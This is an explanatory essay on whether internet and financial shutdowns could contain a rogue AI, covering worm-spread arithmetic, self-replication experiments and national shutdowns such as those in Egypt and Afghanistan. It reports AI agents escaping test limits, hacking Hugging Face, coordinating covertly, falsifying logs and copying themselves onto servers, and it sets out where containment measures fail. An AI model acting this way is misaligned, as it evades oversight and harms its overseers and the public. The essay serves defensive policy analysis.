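# Internet and financial shutdowns as emergency responses to rogue AI: feasibility and cost

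## What an emergency shutdown of networks or money is meant to do

An emergency shutdown is an order to temporarily stop a network, a payment system or a market, made because the stoppage is expected to do less harm than whatever it interrupts. Governments cut internet access during protests and elections and remove foreign banks from payment networks as a sanction, and stock exchanges pause trading when prices fall too fast. Researchers and legislators now discuss using the same tools when an AI system is acting outside its developer's control and the developer cannot stop it. The idea is to cut the internet or freeze finance until engineers can stop the system.

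Emergency shutdowns vary widely in scale. Cutting the network can mean disconnecting one data centre, closing a country's international links or trying to bring down the internet everywhere. Freezing finance can mean blocking a single account or closing a stock exchange. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" and a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". All these measures take away something the AI system uses, without acting on the system itself.

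Politicians took up the idea in 2026. In July, according to the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Within about a week in September, an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of extinction, the company's chief executive called for slower progress, and its co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches. President Trump said that "we always have something to stop them", but Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill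 switches before disaster strikes*, points out that advanced systems run across many computers and can't be switched off at a single point.

The British government, by contrast, rejected calls for a last-resort shutdown power, and the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed "Power to stop" among the gaps in British AI regulation.

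Most of the debate about shutting down a rogue AI concerns an off switch inside the AI company. Shutting down networks or financial systems becomes relevant when that switch fails, usually because copies of the AI are running on machines the company doesn't own.

### Loss of control, containment and neutralisation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The second condition excludes an agent that misbehaves only until an engineer types a command to stop it. The definition also excludes a criminal's use of an obedient AI system, since the authorities can arrest the criminal or give orders to the system's owner.

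Other definitions are looser. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, counts any case in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways their developers or users did not intend, however difficult recovery would be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires "no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people passively cede control. The stricter wording suits shutdowns better, because nobody would take a country offline over a fault that the developer could fix in an hour. Shutdowns are also a poor response to passive loss of control. If a society has come to depend on AI for its decisions, cutting the network removes that AI without replacing it.

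Vermeer uses "rogue AI" to mean a system responsible for a loss of control, whether or not the system is malicious or conscious. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly defines capabilities such as deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects.

The Report names three conditions for loss of control: the system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. In February 2026, before the July breach, the Report judged that systems at the time did not meet the first condition. It noted, for example, that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. A shutdown acts on the third condition by withdrawing access, but only after people have granted that access or the system has taken it.

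A shutdown can achieve containment, which means stopping the AI system from spreading or acting further. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) states that a contained system may survive, so long as it can no longer operate freely. Neutralisation is the separate job of removing the system and its copies so that services can safely return. If the authorities restore the network before neutralising the system, they return to roughly the position they were in before the shutdown, except that the shutdown has already caused disruption and a system capable of learning has seen how they respond.

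A shutdown gives responders time, but no measure that acts on networks or money neutralises a rogue AI. Vermeer writes that with each method of shutting down the internet he examines, responders would still have to eradicate the AI by some other means, and to coordinate without the internet while doing so. The value of a shutdown depends on what they can do with the time.

### What a running AI system depends on

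A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, that does nothing while it is stored on a disk. To act, it needs chips to run on, electricity, a network connection, and credentials such as passwords, access tokens and accounts. Sometimes it also needs money to rent more machines or pay people. Gruetzemacher's list of "survival dependencies" also includes factories and robots, but those matter to a system that must maintain itself for months or years. In an emergency lasting hours or days, the model can run on existing hardware.

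Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, observe that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could host a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could have produced it. They order the possible responses from monitoring up to disconnection from the electrical grid, and give a reason why each might fail. The table regroups those responses by what they take away, and adds money, which their list leaves out.

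| What the system needs | Who could remove it, and how | What could defeat the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The developer shuts down the model, or the data centre's operator shuts down the facility | Copies run on machines outside the developer's control; the operator is unwilling or out of reach |
| Electricity | A utility or grid operator cuts the supply | Backup power on site keeps the machines running |
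| Network access | An operator unplugs its own links, or a government compels carriers and exchange points to disconnect them | One missed path keeps the system online, and the software keeps running offline |
| Credentials | The developer or a cloud provider revokes them | The system holds accounts that no human knows about |
| Money | Banks freeze accounts; authorities block payment messages or halt trading | The system uses stolen or prepaid machines, or receives funds through another channel |

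Taking a building offline is much harder when a government has to compel it. A willing operator can disconnect the building by hand, but a government must reach every company with a line into it, under laws that Colgan and colleagues describe as ill-suited, untested or both.

Their hypothetical case shows how these needs are connected. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm falsified logs. Cutting the data centre's connection would immediately separate the agent from its victims, provided no copy was running elsewhere. Freezing the firm's accounts would stop the income,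 but the agent would keep working until someone acted on the unpaid lease on its machines.

Financial measures mostly limit a rogue AI's growth. They make it harder for the system to acquire more chips but do little about the chips it already has. However, if the harm is itself financial, such as manipulating share prices or draining accounts, stopping payments or trades stops it directly.

### How a packet crosses the internet

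Suppose that someone in Lyon opens a page at example.org, and that the server holding the page stands in northern Virginia.

The laptop first needs a numerical address, because computers on the internet find one another by number. The Domain Name System, or DNS, supplies this address. The laptop sends the name to a resolver, a machine usually run by its internet provider. If the resolver has looked up the name recently, it returns the stored answer. Otherwise it works down a hierarchy of servers. A root server points it to the servers for .org, one of those points it to the server for example.org, and that server returns the address. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world.

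The laptop then breaks its request into packets, small blocks of data that each carry the sender's address and the destination's. The first packet goes through the home router to the provider's network, which is an autonomous system, meaning a network or group of networks under one routing policy. The internet consists of tens of thousands of these systems, and no central office plans the routes between them. They exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The network in Virginia announces to its neighbours that it can deliver packets to a certain block of addresses. The neighbours add themselves to the path and pass the announcement on, and within minutes routers in Lyon have one or more paths to Virginia. The provider chooses among these paths by its own rules, which reflect cost as well as distance.

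The packet now moves from network to network along the chosen path. It may pass between networks at an internet exchange point, where many networks connect to exchange traffic, or over a private link between two companies. It crosses the Atlantic through an undersea cable, as does more than 99 per cent of intercontinental traffic, according to a figure Vermeer cites. The hosting company's routers then deliver it to the server. The reply may return by a different route, and the round trip takes about a tenth of a second.

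A government can interfere at each of these stages, with different results. If DNS stops working, most people lose the internet in practice, but the cables and routes still work, and software that has stored the numerical address can still connect. If a network withdraws its routes, which takes a single kind of BGP message, packets from outside no longer have a path to it. The physical line still works, though, and two sites with a private link can keep using it.

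Unplugging the equipment is the most thorough method but also the most laborious. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active exchange points, there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and large content companies own private fibre that bypasses the public exchanges. Even completely cutting off a building from outside networks would not stop traffic inside it, where thousands of copies of a model could keep exchanging data.

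### How a payment crosses the world

Money moves less directly, because for the most part only instructions travel. Suppose a firm in Madrid owes a supplier in Singapore 10,000 US dollars.

The firm instructs its bank in Madrid to pay the supplier. The bank checks the balance, screens the names against sanctions lists and deducts the sum from the firm's account. It then sends a message to a bank in New York, where it keeps dollars of its own, asking that bank to pay the Singapore bank. The message typically travels over SWIFT, a cooperative whose network carries instructions between banks. At this point the supplier has not been paid and no dollars have moved between banks.

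If the Singapore bank also keeps an account at that New York bank, the New York bank can complete the transfer with two bookkeeping entries. If it uses a different New York bank, the payment has to pass between the two New York banks. They can send it through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, which moves the sum from one bank's account at the Fed to the other's. This transfer is called settlement, the final step that discharges the debt. Or they can use a system that first clears the payments, which means calculating what each bank owes the others and offsetting payments that run in opposite directions, so that much smaller sums are left to settle. The Singapore bank then credits the supplier. The whole process can take anywhere from minutes to a couple of days.

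Share trading has the same layers. An exchange matches a buyer with a seller in a fraction of a second, a clearing house works out what everyone owes, and in the United States the shares and cash change hands on the next business day. Halting the exchange therefore stops new trades, while trades from the previous business day continue to settle.

As on the internet, the effect of a financial shutdown depends on where it is applied. A bank can stop money at its source by freezing an account, but someone must first identify the account, and a rogue system that uses a front company looks like any other customer. Removing a bank from SWIFT cuts off its usual way of sending payment instructions but doesn't freeze its dollars in New York, so it can still pay if its partners accept instructions by another route. Closing a settlement system such as Fedwire would stop a huge volume of payments at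 once, nearly all of them innocent. Cryptocurrencies settle on their own networks, so none of these steps affects them until someone tries to exchange the coins for ordinary money.

### Four tests for any shutdown

The first test is how quickly a shutdown takes effect after it is ordered. Companies have begun to set themselves short deadlines. Scribner reports that since July, OpenAI's procedure has required responders to pause an agent's activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. A government that needs a court order or the cooperation of forty carriers would be much slower. Detecting the problem adds to the delay and can take longer than everything else. In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, falsified logs hide the problem for weeks, so even an instant shutdown would come late.

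Leakage is the traffic, payments or trades that continue despite the order. A leak that is harmless for one purpose can defeat another, so the percentage that leaks is a poor measure on its own. For example, a connection too slow to carry a large file of weights can still carry instructions to copies that are already in place.

A shutdown also causes collateral damage, or harm to people and services that were never the target. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among the things that now rely on the internet. A shutdown can also hamper the response, since the engineers hunting for the rogue system use the same networks as everyone else. The public suffers the full harm even if the alarm turns out to be false. Gruetzemacher adds that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown when they need one if they expect the harm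 to be manageable.

The last test is whether the authorities can safely reverse the measure. An exchange can reopen on a schedule, while a severed undersea cable needs a repair ship. Knowing when to restore service is harder, because a quiet network looks the same whether the AI system is gone or dormant. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a diagnostic "safe mode" until checks are complete. The only near-certain remedy he identifies is to leave the old network disconnected for good and replace the equipment. He doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage from the AI system had already come close to threatening human survival.

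## How fast and how complete a network cut must be to stop spreading software

The best evidence on how much of a network must be cut off to stop self-copying software comes from computer worms. A worm breaks into a machine, installs a copy of itself and looks for the next machine, without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Engineers have fought worms since 1988, and they work out how fast a response must be using a model from epidemiology.

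### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and let β (beta) be the contact rate, meaning the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches in an hour. Reaching a machine that already has the worm adds nothing, so only the uninfected share, 1 − i, counts. The infected share then grows at the rate

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

At the start, i is close to zero and the number of copies grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/β hours (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Growth slows once most machines are infected, because the copies mostly reach machines that already have one. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) used this equation to study what it would take to contain a worm on the real internet.

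An emergency response changes the equation in two places. A network cut blocks some share of contacts, c, so the contact rate falls from β to β(1 − c). Responders also clean infected machines at some hourly rate, γ (gamma):

di/dt = β(1 − c)i(1 − i) − γi

Early in the outbreak, the number of copies grows at the rate β(1 − c) − γ. It shrinks only if β(1 − c) is smaller than γ. If nobody is removing copies, γ is zero, and an incomplete cut slows the growth but does not stop it.

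Suppose that copies of a rogue AI double every hour, so that one copy becomes 10,000 in about 13 hours. If the authorities block 97 per cent of contacts from the beginning, the doubling time rises to about 33 hours and the AI takes 18 days to reach 10,000 copies. To make the outbreak shrink, responders would have to clean the average infected machine within about 87 minutes if there were no cut, or within 48 hours with the 97 per cent cut.

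The model's biggest assumption is random contact, in which every infected machine is equally likely to reach every other, but real networks have hubs. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a 2026 paper on AI trading systems, describes a classic result that an infection persists only above a threshold set by the contact and cure rates. The paper adds that this threshold falls towards zero in networks where a few machines have an enormous number of connections. In such a network, a removal rate that looks sufficient on average may not stop the spread.

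How far a worm spreads in a given time also depends on luck, because one that happens to hit a few good targets in its first minutes stays ahead. In 100 simulated outbreaks of the same worm, Moore and colleagues found that it had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines after four hours on average, but a planner would have to allow for 80 per cent to cover 95 of the 100 outbreaks.

For shutdowns, the more serious gap is that the equation uses a single number, c, for all contacts. A country that closes its international links, as Iran has done, blocks every contact across its border but none inside it. Within the closed country, a worm that picks addresses at random from the whole world would slow down a great deal, because most of its attempts would go abroad and fail. A worm that mostly targets nearby addresses, a type that appeared as early as 2001, would hardly slow down at all. The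 equation therefore describes how a cut affects spread between regions, but gives very little information about spread within a region that already has a copy.

### The *Internet Quarantine* simulations

Moore and colleagues modelled their worm on Code Red, which struck in July 2001. They put 360,000 vulnerable machines among the roughly 4.3 billion possible internet addresses and had each infected machine try ten random addresses a second. They compared address blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filtering, which blocks any traffic that matches the worm's code, whichever machine it comes from. A defence counted as fully effective if, in 95 per cent of runs, it held the infection to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

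Moore and colleagues found that blacklisting had to take effect within 20 minutes of each infection to stop the worm, even if every machine on the internet took part. This follows from the equation, because an infected machine making ten attempts a second needs about 20 minutes on average to find a new victim. If the other machines block it sooner, it infects fewer than one machine on average, and the outbreak dies out. With a delay of two hours or more, the worm infected every vulnerable machine within a day.

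Content filtering allowed two hours to respond, because capturing one copy of the worm was enough to block all later ones. Both deadlines shrink quickly as worms get faster. To hold the infection to 10 per cent against a worm making 100 attempts a second, blacklisting had to act within 3 minutes and filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to act within about 2 minutes.

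Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everybody takes part. They rebuilt the internet's map from a routing table of 19 July 2001, which listed 11,582 autonomous systems, and placed 338,652 machines that Code Red had really infected on that map. With filtering after two hours, the result depended far more on which networks joined than on how many:

| Who filters | Share of machine-to-machine paths covered | Infected after 24 hours |
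|---|---|---|
| Customer networks in 75% of autonomous systems | 74.6% | Over 25% |
| The 20 best-connected networks | 95.0% | A minority |
| The 40 best-connected networks | 98.2% | Under 5% |

The large carriers matter because other networks' traffic passes through them. But these numbers describe the internet of 2001. Today's internet has several times as many autonomous systems, and big content companies move much of their traffic over private fibre, so the table does not show that getting forty carriers to act would stop a worm now.

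Faster worms still spread when the top 100 networks filtered traffic. The filters left open only 0.3 per cent of the paths between autonomous systems and 1.1 per cent of the paths between individual machines, but a worm making 100 attempts a second still reached at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines, even when the filters switched on in under a second. The number of machines infected by such a worm normally doubles in under a minute and a half. According to the growth equation, blocking 98.9 per cent of the worm's contacts lengthens the doubling time to about two hours, which still allows eleven doublings in a day.

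### Code Red and Slammer

The real Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001, according to CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego. At its peak it infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute. Its measured doubling time was about 37 minutes, compared with about 14 minutes for the version simulated in *Internet Quarantine*, so the paper's deadlines are somewhat strict for the real worm.

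No one blocked Code Red quickly and completely enough to stop it. Network operators filtered traffic by hand, some by blocking the port that web traffic uses and others by matching the worm's code, but this protected only parts of the internet. Patching was even slower. *Internet Quarantine* reports that it took sixteen days for most vulnerable machines to be patched, and thousands remained unpatched after six weeks. If the number of vulnerable machines halved in roughly sixteen days, a cut would have had to block more than 99.8 per cent of contacts for patching to outpace the worm.

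In January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, spread too fast for defenders to keep up. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds and found that more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines were infected within ten minutes. In an announcement to a security mailing list, they counted at least 75,000 infected machines and explained that Slammer spread so quickly because it did not wait for a reply from one target before trying the next. Each copy could therefore send attempts as fast as its processor and connection allowed.

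At that pace, an infected machine finds its first victim in about 12 seconds, so blacklisting would have had to work within that time. To limit the spread from a single initial copy to 1 per cent of the eventual victims, filters would have needed to be running everywhere within about 80 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same group, concluded that human response was ineffective. Slammer would have saturated the internet before an official could read a briefing, consult a lawyer and sign an order. Only automatic filters could help against software this fast, and somebody would have to accept the false alarms.

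### The Morris worm, and a cut that slowed the repair

The first big worm outbreak shows a problem that the equation leaves out. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program from a computer at MIT. It got into Unix machines through a programming error, a debugging feature left open in the mail software and weak passwords, and spread across the early internet within hours. It deleted nothing, but a design mistake made it damaging. Because a machine could falsely report that it already had a copy, Morris made the program install itself one time in seven even when a machine reported having one. Copies piled up on the same machines until the machines could do no other work.

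The worm infected several thousand machines. By a common estimate, repeated in the network operators' discussion *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, that was a tenth of all machines then on the internet.

Programmers at Berkeley had a first set of fixes within about twelve hours and emailed them over the network that the worm was clogging. By then many sites had disconnected themselves. On 3 November the Defense Communications Agency also closed the gateways between MILNET, the military's unclassified network, and ARPANET, the research network where much of the repair work was happening. This stopped further copies from crossing into MILNET but did not affect the copies already inside. It also blocked the fixes, so administrators on the military side had to get their information by telephone or through other contacts.

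Andrew Sudduth, a friend of Morris's at Harvard, had anonymously posted an even earlier warning, with instructions for stopping the worm, early on 3 November. But mail relays were overloaded or disconnected, and the message reached most people after the crisis had passed. Jon Rochlis and Mark Eichin, who reverse-engineered the worm at MIT, concluded that sites which disconnected at the first sign of trouble had hurt themselves and others. Those sites could not report their findings or get the fixes, and mail that normally passed through them got stuck.

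The disconnections lowered both β(1 − c) and γ. In the example above, responders had 48 hours per machine after a 97 per cent cut, but much of that benefit is lost if the cut also triples the time they need. A planner should therefore want a separate channel for distributing fixes in place before ordering any cut. Such a channel was easier to improvise in 1988, when the telephone network did not run over the internet.

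### Large files and scarce hardware

Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet. An AI model's weights can take up hundreds of billions of bytes, so they take time to send even over a good connection. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the minimum time to send one, in seconds, is 8 trillion divided by the line's speed in bits per second. The smaller file in this table is about the size of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model (anybody can download its weights).

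| Speed of the connection | 1 terabyte | 119 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

So a partial measure that would be useless against Slammer could work against the copying of weights. Throttling a line to 1 Mbit/s would stretch the terabyte transfer to three months. But data centres have connections of 10 Gbit/s and more, and at those speeds the copying could finish before anyone has read the alert.

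The copy then needs a computer that can run it. Capable models need graphics processors, or GPUs, with a lot of memory, which most computers lack, so searching for targets at random is a poor strategy. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that a current large model's size would make its covert spread easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. But *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, judges that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster nobody monitors.

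Both claims can be right, because a 119-gigabyte upload would stand out at a dentist's office but be routine at a data centre that hosts AI companies. Scarce hardware limits the number of copies, but it also makes them more likely to run in places where their traffic looks normal.

### What tests of self-replication have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench, the first broad benchmark for self-replication. It breaks self-replication into tasks such as buying computing power, obtaining weights, installing them on a new machine and keeping access to it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that, on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models had passed 60 per cent by summer 2025. Models did best at getting money and computing power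 and worst at the later stages. The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

Using another benchmark, *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) also found significant obstacles to making copies that persist, including models losing track of the context of their work. But passing separate tasks is weaker evidence than completing the whole chain, which researchers began testing in 2026.

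*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of an AI model there. Excluding refusals, the success rate rose from 6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU, copied itself in 33 per cent of runs.

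In a separate test, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on one machine. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes to spread through three more machines, in the US, Finland and India, with each copy launching the next attack without human help. Each step took about 54 minutes on average, so today's models can roughly match the one-hour doubling time in the example above under favourable conditions.

The conditions were very favourable to the model. Each server had one easy flaw and no defences, the application exposed the server's password, and the model knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable GPU servers is probably the main bottleneck in the wild. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worry more about criminals using such agents than about AI going rogue on its own. The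 distinction matters less for a network cut, because the copies spread in the same way whoever started them.

Slow detection is the main weakness of any response. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to notice an intruder. If copies doubled every hour and each survived for ten days on average, a cut would have to block about 99.4 per cent of contacts to reduce their number.

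Meanwhile, the hardware requirement is falling. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that small models may be months from being able to copy themselves onto small devices, and warned that such a replicator would be "challenging to shut down" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) struggled to finish it.

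In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers ran a small model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments do not show self-replication, because the controlling model ran elsewhere. They have a point about self-replication, but the TV boxes do show that a model can run on hardware that a data-centre shutdown would not affect. If a capable model ever runs on such hardware, a plan built around a few thousand known buildings will miss it.

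### Spreading without copying the weights

An AI system can also spread to new machines without copying its weights to them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm driven by an open-weight model and released in an isolated network of 33 machines with planted security flaws. Only five of the machines counted as having GPUs. On the others, the worm ran as a small program that sent its queries over the network to a model running elsewhere, so even simple household devices could carry it.

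Over seven days the worm spread to 61.8 per cent of the network on average, across 15 runs. That is between four and five doublings in a week, much slower than Slammer, although the network was so small that the worm had little room to grow. The runs may also overstate the worm's speed, because a shared pool of GPUs ran its model. In a separate test by Guan and colleagues, the worm managed to set up its model on a newly captured GPU machine in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts.

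This worm works out a new attack for each target, which should worry anyone planning a cut. Against Code Red, content filtering gave defenders two hours to respond, compared with 20 minutes for blacklisting, because every copy looked the same. *Internet Quarantine* notes that filtering loses this advantage if each copy looks different. Responders would then have to identify infected machines one by one, on the shorter deadline. Guan and colleagues add that surviving copies can reinfect cleaned machines.

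The same design has a weakness, because a copy without its own model stops reasoning when it can't reach one. A cut between the small devices and the GPU machines would disable many such copies at once, at least until a path reopened, but copies with their own weights would keep running. Responders would want to know early which kind they were facing, since they would need to isolate a handful of GPU machines if the copies relied on a remote model, but find every copy if each had its own weights.

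Sometimes agents need to pass on only an idea, not software. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, cite an outside investigation that counted roughly 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents in the attack. Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, suggest that bad behaviour can spread between agents like an infection, when one agent finds a forbidden shortcut and others adopt it.

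To test the second step, Wu and colleagues gave agents half-finished work in which a previous agent had already begun doing something prohibited. Agents that took harmful actions in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks did so in 40 to 95 per cent of these. They did not show a chain of infections running by itself, and it is still unclear whether the July agents influenced each other in this way. If the July agents did, a shutdown would have to block a few kilobytes of text, which would pass in under a second through a line throttled to 1 Mbit/s, and the agents receiving it would be ones their owners had installed on purpose.

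## How governments cut a country off the internet

A planner can use the growth equation to estimate how many contacts a network cut must block. The best evidence of how many a government can block comes from national shutdowns. Governments order these to suppress protests, hinder attackers or stop cheating in exams, but the engineering is the same as for containing software. Several shutdowns stopped more than 99 per cent of a country's international traffic within a few hours. None stopped all of it, sometimes because the government kept a few connections open for its own purposes.

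### Orders to telecom operators

Most shutdowns start when a government orders telecom companies to cut service. These companies have staff inside the country and need a licence to operate, so the government can usually make them comply without owning any of the equipment.

Before Uganda's presidential election in January 2026, the country's regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access from 18:00 on 13 January. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for millions of customers, describes the shutdown in its review *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026). Traffic fell to almost nothing when the order took effect and stayed there for four days. Traffic between networks inside Uganda also fell, from about 72 gigabits a second to 1 at the country's exchange point, because customers who can't get online can't reach local sites either. The regulator announced full restoration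 on 26 January.

Such an order leaves the cables and routers in place, so operators can restore service as quickly as they cut it. Some governments routinely cut and restore service this way. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) reports ten shutdowns in Sudan in the spring of 2026, lasting about three and a half hours each, and three in Iraq, lasting about 90 minutes each. All were timed to national exams.

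### Route withdrawal in Egypt and Afghanistan

An operator's bluntest option is to withdraw its routes, which means it stops announcing its addresses to other networks. Traffic inside the operator's own network and telephone calls can continue. The government needs influence only over the companies that announce the country's addresses, but it can't exempt anyone who uses a withdrawn address.

Withdrawing routes mainly stops packets coming in. If the operator's outgoing links still work, packets can leave, but replies cannot get back, which breaks almost everything people do online. A worm like Slammer, which never waited for replies, could in principle still send copies abroad.

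Egypt withdrew its routes shortly after midnight local time on 28 January 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Dainotti's *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (2011), which the research database Lantern summarises, reports that about 2,500 of Egypt's 2,928 visible address blocks disappeared in the 20 minutes after 22:12 GMT, and that only 176 (6 per cent) were left by 23:30. The monitoring company Renesys, quoted in LWN's *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011), counted about 3,500 lost routes and timed the loss at 22:34.

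One provider in ten, Noor Data Networks, seemed largely unaffected at first (Williams, 2011, *How Egypt shut down the internet*). Its routes disappeared on 31 January, taking the Egyptian stock exchange's website offline. In *Connectivity status for Egypt*, O'Brien (2011) told other network operators that Noor's support staff were attributing the outage to "technical problems". The cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt seemed to work normally, according to the Renesys analysis reposted in Infowarrior's *Egypt Leaves the Internet too*. A country can therefore go offline without cutting off its neighbours. Egypt's routes began to return on 2 February, five and a half days after they vanished, and more than 2,500 address blocks were back within half an hour.

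Afghanistan's shutdown in 2025 was shorter but broader, because it also cut telephone service. The Taliban began by cutting fibre connections in Balkh province on 15 September, saying they wanted to prevent immorality, and extended the ban to as many as 15 provinces. Telecom operators tried to negotiate with the government but failed, according to the Internet Society. The whole country went offline on 29 September.

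*Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (Belson, 2025) reports that just after 17:00 local time, the number of announced blocks of 256 IPv4 addresses fell from 604 to 197 in 20 minutes. The number kept falling for another hour and a half, and eight were left at the end of the day. Traffic from Kabul stopped about half an hour after traffic from other regions, possibly because one mobile operator, Afghan Wireless, shut down more gradually.

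Afghanistan has no national filtering system. Doug Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik, said in *Taliban's internet shutdown in Afghanistan* (Hasrat-Nazimi and Sirat, 2025) that the Taliban could still order telecom companies to disconnect the country. The shutdown was indiscriminate. *Out of reach* (2025), a briefing by the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), reports that people couldn't make mobile calls or send text messages, and that the police had to rely on high-frequency radio and motorcycle couriers.

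Service returned after about 47 hours, reportedly on the prime minister's orders. *A two-day internet blackout shows even the Taliban can't turn back time* (Whiteman, 2025) cites Madory as saying that fewer than ten providers would have had to reconnect the country by hand. During the cut, some people sent messages through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Others drove to the Torkham border crossing, where Afghan SIM cards still worked.

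### Mobile-only cuts in Iran and Russia

A government that wants to keep businesses and offices online can cut mobile data and leave fixed lines running, which requires the cooperation of a handful of mobile operators. Iran did this in 2022, during the protests that followed the death of Mahsa Amini in custody. According to *IRAN* (2026) by Filterwatch, a digital-rights project that monitors Iran, the three main mobile networks went down at about 16:00 and returned around midnight on 13 consecutive days, roughly 100 hours in total. Traffic on fixed lines rose during the cuts, which suggests that some people switched to them.

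Russia has cut mobile internet mainly to defend against drones. From May 2025, operators repeatedly switched off mobile data in one region after another, and officials said Ukrainian drones could use the networks to navigate. The cuts lasted from hours to weeks and continued into 2026, while fixed lines generally kept working. In September 2025 the digital ministry published a whitelist of Russian sites and apps that would stay available on phones during a cut, including government services and the social network VK.

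Russian operators also began blocking data and text messages for 24 hours on SIM cards that had just returned from abroad, so that a drone carrying one would have no connection when it crossed the border. The owner of a Russian SIM card can end the block early by solving a captcha, a puzzle meant to tell people from machines, but today's AI models can often solve captchas too.

Cutting mobile data would do little to contain a rogue AI, because data centres use fixed lines. It would help mainly if the AI ran on phones, or controlled drones or other devices that connect through the mobile network.

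### Iran's move from withdrawal to filtering

Iran has changed its method more than any other country. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes the country's two connections to the outside world. The state-run Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) carries most international traffic, and a research institute known as IPM serves mainly universities. Iran has spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, a domestic internet meant to keep local services running when the country disconnects from the global internet.

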